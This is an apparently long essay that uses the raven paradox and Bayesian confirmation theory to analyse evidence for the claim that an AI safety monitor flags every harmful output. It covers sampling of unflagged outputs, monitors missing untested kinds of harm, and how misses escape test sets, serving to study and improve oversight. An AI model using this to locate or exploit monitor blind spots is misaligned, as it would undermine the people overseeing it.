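Good tried to refute Hempel's version too. In a 1968 reply, which Fitelson quotes, he imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic, English syntax and probability but has not yet observed anything. The baby considers it extremely unlikely that ravens exist. If there are none, "all ravens are black" is true because it has no counterexamples, so the baby considers the claim extremely probable. But if there are ravens, they may well come in several colours. Discovering a single black raven would therefore make the baby less confident that all ravens are black.

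Fitelson and Hawthorne find Good's argument unconvincing because he had no theory of which probabilities someone without any experience should have. Maher had such a theory, derived from Carnap's work. According to Fitelson, Maher showed in 2004 that, with probabilities of this kind, an instance can lower the probability of a universal claim even when nothing else is known. The result also holds for natural kinds, so Quine's restriction to them does not avoid the problem.

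Maher gave an informal example using unicorns. "All unicorns are white" is almost certainly true, because there are almost certainly no unicorns. If someone found a white one, a unicorn of another colour would seem less incredible, and the claim would become less probable.

Safety claims about very rare outputs have the same structure. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model never writes instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer also thinks that, if the model does write them, the monitor is equally likely to flag every set or to flag each set with a probability of one half. The claim that the monitor flags all such instructions then starts with a probability of 99.5%, mostly because there is probably nothing to flag. If the model then writes a first set of instructions and the monitor flags it, the probability of the claim falls to about 67%, because the developer now knows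 that the model writes such instructions. Yet the developer has more reason than before to trust the monitor, since the probability that it can catch every such output has risen from one half to two thirds.

Whether instances confirm when nothing else is known depends on the starting probabilities. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (Afshar and Sunehag, 2013) points out that an earlier paper, *Inductive Logic and the Ravens Paradox* (Maher, 1999), used a simpler probability function under which both instances and white shoes confirm. It also argues that Hempel cannot avoid the problem by excluding background knowledge, because starting probabilities can have the same effect. Someone who may not assume that an object is a raven can instead start with a probability of nearly 1 that it is one, and will then reason in almost the same way as someone who assumes it.

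Complete ignorance would therefore require unbiased starting probabilities as well as an absence of facts. The usual way to get these probabilities is to treat every complete description of the world as equally probable, but then nobody could learn from experience, because observed objects would provide no evidence about unobserved ones. The toy case with two outputs worked this way.

Afshar and Sunehag suspect that people accept Nicod's rule because they confuse it with reasoning by analogy. Observing one black raven normally makes it more probable that the next raven found will be black. This prediction is about a single raven and does not imply that "all ravens are black" has become more probable. In the nerve agent example, the catch raises the probability that the monitor would flag another set of such instructions from 75% to about 83%, but lowers the probability of the universal claim.

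### Support that reaches the untested cases

Fitelson lists Ken Gemes among the philosophers who reject the equivalence condition, but Gemes found a way to keep it. In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, he accepts that a white shoe may raise the probability that all ravens are black but denies that this is the kind of support people care about.

In his illustration, June wants to know whether her daughters Laura and Sophie have passed the bar exam. Her secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. If each daughter had an independent 50% chance of passing, this news raises the probability that both passed from 25% to 33%. But June would be foolish to celebrate, because the news also lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 50% to 33%.

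Gemes says that evidence "really confirms" a claim only if it raises the probability of the claim and of every part of its content. His definition of "part" excludes artificial consequences such as "the claim is true or the moon is round". A white shoe establishes one part of "all ravens are black", namely that this object is black if it is a raven, but it may not raise the probability of the part about some other object. Gemes calls it content-cutting when evidence settles part of a claim and leaves the rest as uncertain as before. The rise from 56.25% to 75% in the toy case with two outputs was pure content-cutting.

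The definition gives equivalent sentences the same support, so rewording a safety claim does not change how well it is supported. It also suits someone about to release a model, who knows how the tested outputs turned out and wants to know about the untested ones. But it does not establish that catches support claims about untested outputs and harmless outputs do not. Gemes concedes the same point about ravens and shoes, because showing that a black raven really confirms that all ravens are black would require solving David Hume's problem of how observed cases can justify beliefs about unobserved ones.

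### Selective confirmation

Israel Scheffler and Nelson Goodman gave up the equivalence condition. In 1972 they proposed a stricter relation called selective confirmation, under which evidence must fit a claim and also conflict with the contrary claim. The contrary of "all ravens are black" is "all ravens are non-black". A black raven fits the first and conflicts with the second. A white shoe fits both, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. This explains well why the shoe seems useless to someone who wants to know what colour ravens are.

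But the shoe does conflict with "all non-black things are ravens", the contrary of "all non-black things are non-ravens", so it selectively confirms the contrapositive and not the original. For the monitor, the verdicts depend on the wording as follows. The third wording is equivalent to the other two, and its contrary is "every output is a miss".

| Output | "Every harmful output is flagged" | "Every unflagged output is harmless" | "Every output is something other than a miss" |
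|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Supports | Neutral | Supports |
| False alarm | Neutral | Neutral | Supports |
| Harmless and unflagged | Neutral | Supports | Supports |
| Miss | Refutes | Refutes | Refutes |

Suppose a developer tests the monitor on 1,000 harmful outputs and it flags them all. Under selective confirmation, the test report supports "every harmful output is flagged" but not "every unflagged output is harmless". Operators rely on the second wording whenever they release an unflagged output without reading it, so the report would not support that practice. A regulator could also reject the developer's evidence, or accept false alarms as evidence, just by rewording the claim.

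A defender of selective confirmation can reply that the report supports the first wording, and that anyone who accepts the first wording may deduce the second. This keeps the deductions that Hempel said scientists need. But then the 1,000 catches can give someone a good reason to believe the second wording without being evidence for it. It seems better to say, with Scheffler and Goodman, that a catch rules out a rival hypothesis that a harmless output does not. If we treat this as a difference in which rivals the evidence excludes, we can keep the equivalence condition.

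### Changing the logic

The paradox also depends on the rule that a universal claim is equivalent to its contrapositive, which some logicians have disputed. Sylvan and Nola (1991), in *Confirmation without paradoxes*, propose replacing classical logic with a relevant logic, in which a valid "if ... then" requires a real connection between the two parts. They claim that this removes all the paradoxes of confirmation.

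*Bayesian confirmation, connexivism and an unkindness of ravens* (Ramírez-Cámara 2018) describes how relevant logicians can object to the equivalence condition. One option is to reject contraposition outright, but an "if" weak enough to break that rule is probably too weak to be useful. Another is to argue that a claim such as "all ravens are black" usually leaves some conditions unstated. For the monitor, the full claim might be "if the monitor is running and an output is harmful, then the monitor flags it". Classical logicians can turn this into "if the monitor is running and does not flag an output, then the output is harmless", a step called antilogism that relevant logicians reject.

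Relevant logicians reject this step because it relies on disjunctive syllogism, which they also reject. They can accept that if the monitor does not flag an output, then either the monitor is not running or the output is harmless. But to conclude that the output is harmless, we have to add that the monitor is running and use disjunctive syllogism to rule out the first alternative.

This is a serious drawback, because an operator makes that inference for every unflagged output. Under the proposed logic, an operator could be certain that the monitor flags every harmful output while it is running, that it is running, and that it did not flag this output, and still be unable to deduce that the output is harmless. Ramírez-Cámara also objects that a relevant logic does not solve a related paradox, in which evidence for a hypothesis also seems to support that hypothesis joined to any irrelevant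 statement. To block this second paradox, Sylvan and Nola need another logic, in which "A and B" does not always entail "A", and it is hard to find reasons for adopting that logic other than the paradox itself.

### A measure that gives the two wordings different scores

Lu (2020), in *Channels' Confirmation and Predictions' Confirmation*, drops the equivalence condition by measuring confirmation in another way. Let a be the number of instances of a rule in a sample, and c the number of counterexamples. The degree of confirmation is:

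c* = (a − c) / (the larger of a and c)

The score runs from −1, when there are only counterexamples, to 1, when there are only instances. Things that do not satisfy the "if" part do not affect it, as Nicod's criterion requires. The two wordings of the monitor claim have the same counterexamples, the misses, but different instances, so they usually get different scores.

Suppose again that 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and that a monitor flags 90 of these and nothing else. The rule "if harmful, then flagged" scores (90 − 10)/90, or about 0.89. Its contrapositive, "if unflagged, then harmless", scores (999,900 − 10)/999,900, or about 0.99999. With the monitor switched off, the first score falls to −1 and the second only to about 0.9999. Lu draws the same contrast for medical tests. The score for "if infected, then positive" rises with the test's sensitivity, the share of infected people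 it detects, while the score for "if negative, then uninfected" rises with the share of negative results that are correct.

Distinguishing these is useful, and a test report should say which one it gives. But c* does not measure support for a universal claim. Ten misses refute "every harmful output is flagged", yet the rule still scores 0.89. The score fits "most harmful outputs are flagged" much better. That claim is not equivalent to "most unflagged outputs are harmless", so giving the two different scores does not violate the equivalence condition. When there are no counterexamples, c* is 1 whether the sample contains one catch or a million. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know how much a long run of passes shows.

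### What a claim is about

The intuition that a claim about ravens is about ravens is partly right, even if the equivalence condition holds. In *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, the philosopher G. H. von Wright (1965) traced this intuition to the question the claim answers.

Sometimes people want to know which of several properties all members of a class share. Suppose some guests fall ill after a dinner, and a doctor wants to know which dish all the sick guests ate. If a guest fell ill after eating the oysters but not the chicken, the doctor can rule out the chicken. Guests who stayed well don't help the doctor rule out any dish, because whatever they ate is compatible with both "everyone who fell ill ate the oysters" and "everyone who fell ill ate the chicken". Von Wright proved that, for questions of this type, things outside the class cannot raise the probability of a candidate answer.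 He also thought that things inside the class help only if they eliminate a rival. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know which of several monitors flags every harmful output can learn nothing from harmless ones. If one monitor flags a harmful output and another misses it, the engineer can rule out the second monitor.

At other times people want to know whether a counterexample exists. Von Wright imagined a box of balls and cubes, each black or white, and the hypothesis that all the balls are black. Someone draws objects at random without putting them back. Each draw might produce a white ball, so drawing a black ball, a black cube or a white cube removes an object that could have refuted the hypothesis. Von Wright thought it intuitively clear that all three have value as evidence. Good's example shows that this is not guaranteed, since drawing a black ball may also suggest that the box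 contains many balls, some of them white.

An auditor who draws outputs at random from a log to look for misses is asking the question about the box. A harmless output then gives the monitor claim some support, even though the claim seems to be about harmful outputs. The auditor need not check whether the monitor flagged the harmless output, just as someone who feels a cube in the box need not look at its colour.

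## How much a flagged harmful output and an unflagged harmless one each confirm

Most Bayesians who write about the paradox accept that a white shoe is evidence that all ravens are black, but much weaker evidence than a black raven, so weak that people mistake it for no evidence at all. The idea probably goes back to "On Confirmation", a 1940 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum. Vranas (2003) notes in *Hempel's Raven Paradox* that she also seems to have published the paradox before Hempel did, though she credited it to him.

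### The sizes of the two classes

Hosiasson-Lindenbaum pointed out that there are far fewer ravens than non-black things. To check "all ravens are black" completely, someone could look at the colour of every raven or check whether each non-black thing is a raven. One black raven completes a larger share of the first task than one white shoe does of the second. Hempel reports that she derived from her axioms for degrees of confirmation that the raven confirms the claim more than the shoe does, provided that ravens are few compared with non-black things.

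The same holds for a log of a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful and 990,000 are unflagged. An auditor could determine whether the monitor flagged every harmful output by checking the 100 harmful outputs for flags or the 990,000 unflagged outputs for harm. Finding that one harmful output was flagged completes one hundredth of the first check, while finding that one unflagged output is harmless completes about one millionth of the second.

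Hempel doubted that the assumption about class sizes always holds. Physicists often describe the world using regions of space and time instead of objects. Infinitely many regions contain a raven and infinitely many contain something non-black, and neither infinity is larger. Even if we count ordinary objects, he added, we have to find out empirically which class is larger for each new hypothesis, and this is often hard. Counting a model's outputs raises a milder form of the first problem, because the counts depend on whether an "output" is a sentence, a reply or a whole conversation.

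*A Bayesian Approach to the Paradoxes of Confirmation* (Suppes, 1966) gives an example of the reverse, where the counterpart of a white shoe confirms more than the counterpart of a black raven. The claim is that all voters in a district are literate. Of the adults there, 75% are literate voters, 5% illiterate voters, 15% literate non-voters and 5% illiterate non-voters. A random voter has a 1 in 16 chance of being a counterexample and a random illiterate adult has a 1 in 2 chance, so Suppes recommends checking whether illiterate people vote. Those who don't vote correspond to the white shoe, and they are better evidence for the claim than literate voters.

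### One output drawn at random

To compare the two kinds of evidence, suppose that someone draws one object at random, knowing nothing about it, and then learns both of its properties. According to Fitelson and Hawthorne, nearly all Bayesian treatments of the paradox make three assumptions about such a draw. For the monitor they are:

1. The output is more likely to be unflagged than to be harmful.
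2. The probability that it is harmful is the same whether the monitor claim is true or false.
3. The probability that it is unflagged is also the same either way.

Together these assumptions entail that a flagged harmful output and an unflagged harmless one both confirm the monitor claim, and that the flagged harmful one confirms it more. Many Bayesians strengthen the first assumption and say that non-black things vastly outnumber ravens, so a white shoe gives only tiny support to the claim that all ravens are black.

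Suppose that one output in 10,000 is harmful, that the monitor flags 1% of all outputs, and that, if the claim is false, it misses one harmful output in ten. By the second and third assumptions, every million outputs include 100 harmful ones and 10,000 flagged ones, whether the claim is true or false. All the other numbers follow from these.

| Kind of output | Per million if the claim is true | Per million if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
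|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Harmful and unflagged | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless and flagged | 9,900 | 9,910 | 0.999 |
| Harmless and unflagged | 990,000 | 989,990 | 1.00001 |

For the tester who began by thinking the claim 20% probable, a catch again raises that to 21.7%, but a harmless unflagged output raises it only to 20.00016%. Because the likelihood ratios of independent draws multiply, about 10,400 harmless unflagged outputs together confirm the claim as much as one catch. This is close to 9,900, the number of unflagged outputs for each harmful one. The two figures get closer as the miss rate the tester has in mind gets smaller, so the likelihood ratios support Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's point about class sizes.

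The table also shows that a false alarm counts slightly against the claim, lowering the tester's confidence in it from 20% to 19.98%, even though false alarms are consistent with it. Similarly, a lump of coal is evidence that some ravens are not black. Vranas lists philosophers who have called this consequence awkward, unintuitive or unacceptable, but he doesn't share their worry. Bayesians already say that the support from a white shoe is too small to notice, and they can say the same of the evidence from the coal.

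### Adding up the small amounts

But small amounts of support can add up, and people see many more white shoes than ravens. Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, argues that this undoes the standard answer. Each non-black thing is weak evidence because there are so many of them, but for the same reason we see a great many. Karmon imagines a grandmother who has lived more than twice as long as he has without ever seeing a raven. If all the non-black non-ravens he sees together support the claim as much as all the black ravens do, she has better evidence about the colour of ravens than he has.

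In the monitor example, if the claim is true, a million random outputs should include 100 catches, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 37,600, and 990,000 harmless unflagged outputs, with a combined ratio of about 22,000. On the logarithmic scale that Karmon uses, the harmless outputs provide 95% as much support as the catches. He shows that under the three assumptions, non-black non-ravens could provide as little as 1% of the support that black ravens do only if black ravens would be almost impossible to find were the claim false, about as unlikely as winning the lottery six times in a row. In the monitor example, the developer would have to believe that an imperfect monitor misses practically every harmful output.

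Karmon concludes that a white shoe must provide no support at all, and that statistical considerations alone can't explain why. But his comparison leaves out black things that aren't ravens, although he notes in a footnote that their combined weight against the claim is also not negligible. In the monitor example, these correspond to the 9,900 false alarms, which almost exactly cancel the support from the unflagged harmless outputs. The false alarms have a combined ratio of about 1 in 21,900, so all 999,900 harmless outputs together have a ratio of only about 1.005.

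The cancellation follows from the second assumption, which makes an output equally likely to be harmless whether the claim is true or false. Learning only that an output is harmless therefore has no effect. The only remaining evidence is how often the monitor flags harmless outputs. The assumptions make that rate 0.9901% if the claim is true and 0.9911% if it is false, a difference too small to detect in a million outputs. The same happens with ravens as long as they are rare among both black things and non-black things. The grandmother has seen plenty of both coal and shoes, and has learned almost nothing about ravens from them.

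A developer who reports millions of harmless outputs that the monitor didn't flag, but omits the false alarms, would be exploiting the sum that troubles Karmon. Under the standard assumptions, the reported outputs look like strong evidence only because the developer has left out the false alarms, which offset them.

### Whether the unflagged share depends on the claim

In the table, the third assumption implies that a monitor that misses ten harmful outputs also raises ten extra false alarms, which keeps its total number of flags at 10,000. This is odd, because nothing about monitors suggests that they compensate in this way. It may be more natural to suppose that the monitor treats harmless outputs the same whether or not it misses harmful ones.

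Now suppose we hold the harm rate and the false-alarm rate fixed instead. If the claim is false, there are still 90 catches and 10 misses per million outputs, but there are now 9,900 false alarms and 990,000 harmless unflagged outputs, the same as if the claim were true. A catch still has a ratio of 1.11, while a harmless unflagged output and a false alarm now each have a ratio of exactly 1.

The only change is that the unflagged share when the claim is false has risen from 99% to 99.001%. We can split the evidence from a harmless unflagged output into two parts, as Good did with the black raven. Learning that the output is unflagged now counts very slightly against the claim, because a monitor with misses leaves more outputs unflagged. Learning that this unflagged output is harmless counts very slightly in favour, because it might have been a harmful one that the monitor missed. The likelihood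 ratios for the two parts are about 0.99999 and 1.00001, and their product is exactly 1. Under the third assumption, only the second part remains.

Vranas's objection to the standard answer centres on this assumption. He proved that, given that non-black things far outnumber ravens, the assumption is enough for a white shoe to support the claim, but only minutely. He also proved that something very close to the assumption is necessary for this result, at least if the claim is not extremely improbable to begin with. Yet he found that Bayesians almost never defended it.

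The one explicit argument Vranas found for the assumption was James Woodward's. Woodward thought that learning that all masses obey the law that gravity weakens with the square of distance should not change anyone's estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas replied that this merely restates the assumption for another case, and that someone who doubts the assumption will doubt the example too. He then considered a principle of indifference, under which two hypotheses that give equally good reason to expect some evidence should make it equally probable. This principle would yield the assumption, but it leads to contradictions. Applying it to several ways of sorting the possible populations implies that the chance of drawing a raven doesn't depend on how many ravens there are.

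Vranas thought that attempts to refute the assumption also failed. Maher had argued in 1999 that "all ravens are black" should make non-black things less probable, because it rules out one way of being non-black (being a non-black raven) and no way of being black. Vranas objected that this follows only if the claim leaves the probability of a non-black non-raven unchanged, which Bayesians deny when they say that such an object confirms the claim. He concluded that the share of non-black things may or may not depend on the claim, and that neither view is rationally required. If so, Bayesians can't say that a white shoe *should* make anyone more confident that all ravens are black, but they can still try to explain why people think it irrelevant. Vranas offers the psychological hypothesis that people slip into reasoning by indifference, accept the assumption for that reason, and then mistake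 the minute support for none.

We can often be more definite about monitors than about ravens, because we know something about how a monitor's misses and false alarms are related. Many monitors give each output a score and flag the outputs above a threshold. Suppose the developer suspects that any misses would be due to a threshold set too high. A monitor with that fault would also raise fewer false alarms, say 5,000 per million outputs instead of 9,900. There would then be 994,900 harmless unflagged outputs per million if the claim is false and 990,000 if it is true. Each one would count against the claim, with a ratio of about 0.995, and about 21 of them would offset one catch. A false alarm would have a ratio of 1.98 and be better evidence for the claim than a catch, because it suggests that the threshold is low.

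The third assumption is well supported in one situation, when an operator has already counted the flags in a log and found that exactly 1% of its outputs have one. An output drawn at random from that log then has a 99% chance of being unflagged, whether or not the monitor missed any harmful outputs. Finding it unflagged is therefore no evidence about whether the monitor did. Then finding it harmless slightly supports the claim that the monitor missed nothing, as it would if the output had been drawn from only the unflagged ones.

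### Fitelson and Hawthorne's condition

Fitelson and Hawthorne looked for the exact circumstances in which a black raven supports "all ravens are black" more than a non-black non-raven does, without assuming that either supports it at all. Their answer uses three quantities. In terms of the monitor:

- **p** is the probability that a harmful output is flagged if the claim is false.
- **q** is the probability that the drawn output is unflagged, divided by the probability that it is harmful, if the claim is false.
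- **r** is the same ratio if the claim is true.

They assume only that a catch, a miss and a harmless unflagged output are all possible, and that neither the first nor the last would settle the matter. Then the catch confirms more exactly when

q − (1 − p) > pr

The derivation takes a few steps. Let h₁ be the probability that the output is harmful if the claim is true, and h₀ the same probability if it is false. If the claim is true, the monitor flags every harmful output, so a catch has probability h₁. If it is false, a catch has probability ph₀. The likelihood ratio of a catch is therefore

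h₁ / (ph₀)

If the claim is true, every unflagged output is harmless, so a harmless unflagged output has probability rh₁. If it is false, unflagged outputs have probability qh₀, and (1 − p)h₀ of that belongs to misses, which leaves [q − (1 − p)]h₀. The likelihood ratio of a harmless unflagged output is therefore

rh₁ / ([q − (1 − p)]h₀)

When we divide the first likelihood ratio by the second, h₁ and h₀ cancel:

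[q − (1 − p)] / (pr)

The condition for the flagged harmful output to confirm more than the unflagged harmless one is that this quotient is above 1. The result doesn't depend on either of the two independence assumptions, because h₁ and h₀ have dropped out.

In the first version of the monitor example, p is 0.9 and both q and r are 9,900. The left side of the condition is 9,899.9 and the right side is 8,910, so the flagged harmful output confirms the claim more than the unflagged harmless one does. The quotient is about 1.11, slightly below 1/p. In the version with a fixed false-alarm rate, q is 9,900.1, the left side is 9,900, and the quotient is exactly 1/p. Fitelson and Hawthorne treat 1/p as a benchmark because it is the ratio for learning that an output already known to be harmful is flagged. In the version with the high threshold, q is 9,949.1 and the quotient is about 1.12, even though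 the unflagged harmless output now counts against the claim. The dispute over the third assumption therefore makes almost no difference to the comparison.

When q equals r, the condition reduces to q > 1, which means that unflagged outputs outnumber harmful ones. This is Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's requirement again. Suppose the percentages from Suppes describe the district if the claim is false, and the shares of voters and of illiterate adults are the same if it is true. Then q and r are both one eighth, so the voter example doesn't meet the requirement. An illiterate non-voter has a likelihood ratio of 2, while a literate voter has a ratio of only 1.07.

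The condition can also fail when unflagged outputs are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose harmful outputs are ten times as common if the claim is false, at 1,000 per million, while 99% of outputs are still unflagged. Then q is 990, and the left side of the condition is 989.9, far below 8,910. A catch has a ratio of about 0.11, so it counts heavily against the claim, as the black raven did in Good's example. A harmless unflagged output has a ratio of 1.0001, so it is better evidence for the claim.

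A much smaller difference in the harm rate would also reverse the order. With these figures, harmful outputs need to be only about 11% more common if the claim is false than if it is true. If the suspected miss rate were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, a difference of about 0.1% would be enough. Fitelson and Hawthorne think it plausible that q and r are both enormous and nearly equal for ravens, and few people would expect a world with some white ravens to contain many more ravens. With monitors, there can be a reason to expect a difference in the harm rate. If people who find a gap in a monitor come back to use it, a monitor with gaps will receive more harmful outputs than one without.

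Even where the condition holds, it only ranks the two kinds of evidence. Both might confirm the claim, or both might count against it, the harmless unflagged output more heavily. The condition also leaves out false alarms, which were the strongest evidence in the threshold example. And it compares single cases, so it does not answer Karmon, who compares the totals.

Fitelson and Hawthorne extend the comparison to equal numbers of each kind. If p is 0.9 and q and r are huge and nearly equal, 100 black ravens have a likelihood ratio about 37,600 times as large as that of 100 non-black non-ravens. This treats p as fixed, but they point out that p is an average over all the ways the claim might be false. Suppose a tester thinks that an imperfect monitor is equally likely to miss one harmful output in five or one in 10,000. At the start p is about 0.9, and the first catch has a likelihood ratio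 of about 1.11. After 50 catches in a row, the tester can practically rule out the worse monitor. By then p has risen to about 0.9999, and the next catch has a ratio of about 1.0001.

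## When unflagged cases count: the effect of how cases are chosen

When testers pick an output, they usually already know either whether it is harmful or whether the monitor flagged it, and then they check the other. The four cases that Fitelson and Hawthorne distinguished by what the tester knows first are therefore also four ways to run a test. Suppose again that one output in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor flags 1% of harmless outputs, whether or not the monitor claim is true. If the claim is false, the monitor misses one harmful output in ten.

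| Outputs the tester picks | What the tester finds | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harmful | Flagged | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Known harmful | Not flagged | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unflagged | Harmless | 1 | 0.99999 | 1.00001 |
| Unflagged | Harmful | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Flagged | Harmful | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | 1.11 |
| Flagged | Harmless | 0.9901 | 0.9911 | 0.999 |
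| Known harmless | Flagged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Known harmless | Not flagged | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Let the harm rate be h, the false-alarm rate f and the suspected miss rate m. Each flag on a known harmful output has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − m), or 1.11 as before, and one unflagged harmful output refutes the claim. After 29 known harmful outputs, all flagged, the combined ratio passes 20, which is enough to raise a probability of 50% to 95%.

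Unflagged outputs can refute the claim too. If it is true, they are all harmless. If it is false, harmless unflagged outputs make up (1 − h)(1 − f) of all traffic and misses make up hm. The ratio for finding that an unflagged output is harmless is therefore

1 + hm / [(1 − h)(1 − f)]

which is about 1.00001. A combined ratio of 20 takes about 297,000 unflagged outputs, all harmless. If the monitor really missed one harmful output in ten, a sample of that size would contain three misses on average.

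A flagged output is either a catch or a false alarm, so no flagged output can refute the claim. The mix of the two still provides some evidence, because catches make up a smaller share of the flags when a monitor misses some harmful outputs. If the claim is true, 0.99% of flagged outputs are harmful, and if it is false, 0.89% are. But if a reviewer finds 29 catches and 2,900 false alarms among the flagged outputs, their combined ratio is only 1.17, whereas 29 catches from a set of known harmful outputs have a ratio of 21. Even the 1.17 requires the tester to know the harm rate and the false-alarm rate very accurately. If the harm rate were about 10% lower than the tester believed, a perfect monitor's flags would have the same mix that the tester expects from the faulty one.

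Known harmless outputs are useless for testing the claim, like the ice in Hempel's flame. The monitor flags them with probability f whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is always 1. Testers use them to measure f. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial safety filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), reports separate flag rates for harmful and harmless cases. It warns that a test set with equal numbers of both makes the flags look more reliable than they will be in use, when harm is rare. With the rates assumed here, if a monitor misses one harmful output in ten, about 99% of its flags would be correct on such a set, compared with about 0.9% in real traffic.

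### Why a harmless output can count in one sample and not in another

Two auditors, Ana and Ben, each draw the same harmless, unflagged bread recipe. Ana drew at random from all of the model's traffic, and Ben drew at random from only the unflagged outputs. If the harm and false-alarm rates are fixed, Ana has learned nothing about the monitor claim, while Ben has gained very slight support for it.

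For Ana, learning that the output was unflagged is slight evidence against the claim, and then learning that it was harmless is slight evidence for it, so the two cancel exactly. Ben had decided before drawing that he would take an unflagged output, so finding that it was unflagged gave him no evidence either way. Learning that it was harmless still slightly supports the claim, because he could have drawn a miss instead.

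Ben's method still takes almost as much reading as Ana's for almost the same evidence, though. In 290,000 outputs from all traffic, Ana can expect about 29 harmful ones, and if the monitor flagged all of them, her combined ratio is 21. Ben needs 297,000 outputs to reach 20. All of Ana's evidence comes from the 29 harmful outputs the monitor flagged, while all of Ben's comes from harmless outputs.

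Ben's result is safer than Ana's in one respect, because it can't count against the claim, whatever the rates. If the claim is true, an output he already knows to be unflagged is certain to be harmless. Ana's harmless unflagged outputs would count against the claim if a faulty monitor also raised fewer false alarms, as in the threshold example.

### The selection task

Psychologists have studied the choice between these tests since 1966, when Peter Wason devised the selection task. An experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and people must say which cards to turn over to find out whether it is true. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical answer is the A and the 7.

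Few people give the correct answer, the A and the 7. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite results in which 46% chose the A and the 2, 33% chose only the A, and 4% chose the A and the 7. For the monitor, the A is an output known to be harmful, the K is one known to be harmless, the 2 is a flagged output, and the 7 is an unflagged output. Someone who tests a monitor on harmful examples and then reads through its flags is choosing the A and the 2, the most common choice, and leaves the unflagged outputs unchecked.

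Many psychologists took the results as evidence that people reason badly. Oaksford and Chater argued instead that people choose the cards they expect to learn most from. In their model, a person compares the rule with the hypothesis that the letter and the number are unrelated. The person's uncertainty about which is true is 1 bit when the two are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. A card's value is the average amount by which turning it over would reduce that uncertainty.

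Oaksford and Chater illustrate this with the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Asking people who have eaten tripe how they feel is useful, and asking people who avoid it is pointless. Whether it is more useful to ask sick people or well people if they have eaten tripe depends on how common tripe-eating and sickness are. If both are rare, a well person almost certainly hasn't eaten tripe, whether or not tripe is harmful, so asking will probably reveal little. A sick person is more likely to have eaten it if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Oaksford and Chater assume that people treat the properties in most rules as rare, and this "rarity assumption" makes the 2 more informative than the 7.

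Harmful outputs and flags are both rare, so the same should hold for the monitor. The rival hypothesis would be that the monitor flags 1% of harmful outputs, just as it flags 1% of harmless ones. Starting from even odds, their formula gives these values:

| Output checked | Card | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful | A | 0.96 |
| Flagged | 2 | 0.005 |
| Unflagged | 7 | 0.00005 |
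| Known harmless | K | 0 |

A flagged output provides about 90 times as much evidence as an unflagged one. If the rival is a monitor that misses only one harmful output in ten, the flagged output provides about four times as much.

This explains well why people neglect the contrapositive, but it gives testers little justification for doing so. The model assumes that the frequency of each property is known, and a flagged output loses its value if the tester is unsure of the harm rate. Its measure also treats all reductions in uncertainty alike. Only an unflagged output can be a miss, and a regulator may care much more about finding one dangerous miss than about becoming slightly more confident that there are none.

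Psychologists also disputed the account. Jonathan Evans and David Over called it normatively incorrect, and Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) answers Evans and Over's objection by offering an equivalent measure, and defends the model's assumptions against Laming.

Oaksford and Chater also noticed, in a footnote, the cancellation that separates Ana's case from Ben's. If the experimenter dealt the cards at random, a visible 7 would be slight evidence against the rule, because odd numbers are more common if the rule is false. But the experimenter deliberately lays out one card of each kind, so only the hidden sides provide evidence about the rule.

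### Why known harmful outputs are not enough

Reading unflagged outputs is still useful, even though known harmful outputs provide support about 10,000 times as fast. People can only test a monitor on harmful outputs that somebody has noticed or thought of, and these may be unlike the ones it misses.

Suppose a tester thinks an imperfect monitor has a one in five chance of failing only on a kind of output that nobody included in the test set, such as threats in Surzhyk. Then an imperfect monitor has at least a 20% chance of passing every test, so the combined likelihood ratio, which is 4.2 after 29 passes, can never exceed 5 however many more tests the monitor passes. A random sample of unflagged outputs doesn't have this ceiling as a test of the traffic it comes from, because every miss in that traffic is equally likely to be sampled.

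OpenAI's test of the monitor for its internal coding agents is open to this objection. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026 that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. Those cases are useful because nobody used the monitor to find them. But employees tend to report behaviour that is easy to notice, and a monitor could catch all of that while missing what employees overlooked.

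Testers can get the same evidence from far fewer unflagged outputs by reading the most suspicious ones first. If the monitor scores outputs, they can start just below the threshold for a flag. In the running example, a faulty monitor leaves one miss among every 99,000 unflagged outputs. If all the misses lie in the most suspicious 1%, that group contains one miss among every 990 outputs. Each harmless output from it has a ratio of about 1.001, so it takes about 3,000 of them to reach a combined ratio of 20.

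The saving depends on the scores. If a monitor completely fails to detect some kind of harm, it will score those harmful outputs among the least suspicious. If the tester thinks this has a one in ten chance of happening, reading only the top 1% can't raise the ratio above 10, so some of the sample has to come from the other 99%.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem when a court orders one side to hand over every relevant document from an archive of millions. They usually search by keyword or with a trained classifier, and people review what the search returns. Grossman and Cormack explain in their glossary of such methods that the lawyers presume the rest, called the null set, to be irrelevant. An elusion test checks that presumption. Reviewers read a random sample of the null set to estimate what share of the set is relevant.

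The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered such a test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), a drug-pricing case. Both sides had agreed to search by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2%. The defendants objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it, and the court sided with the plaintiffs. It reasoned that any search will miss some relevant documents, and that sampling the unmatched documents is the way to find out how many. Under the plaintiffs' proposal, the defendants would hand over any relevant documents found in the sample, and both sides would then discuss whether to change the search terms.

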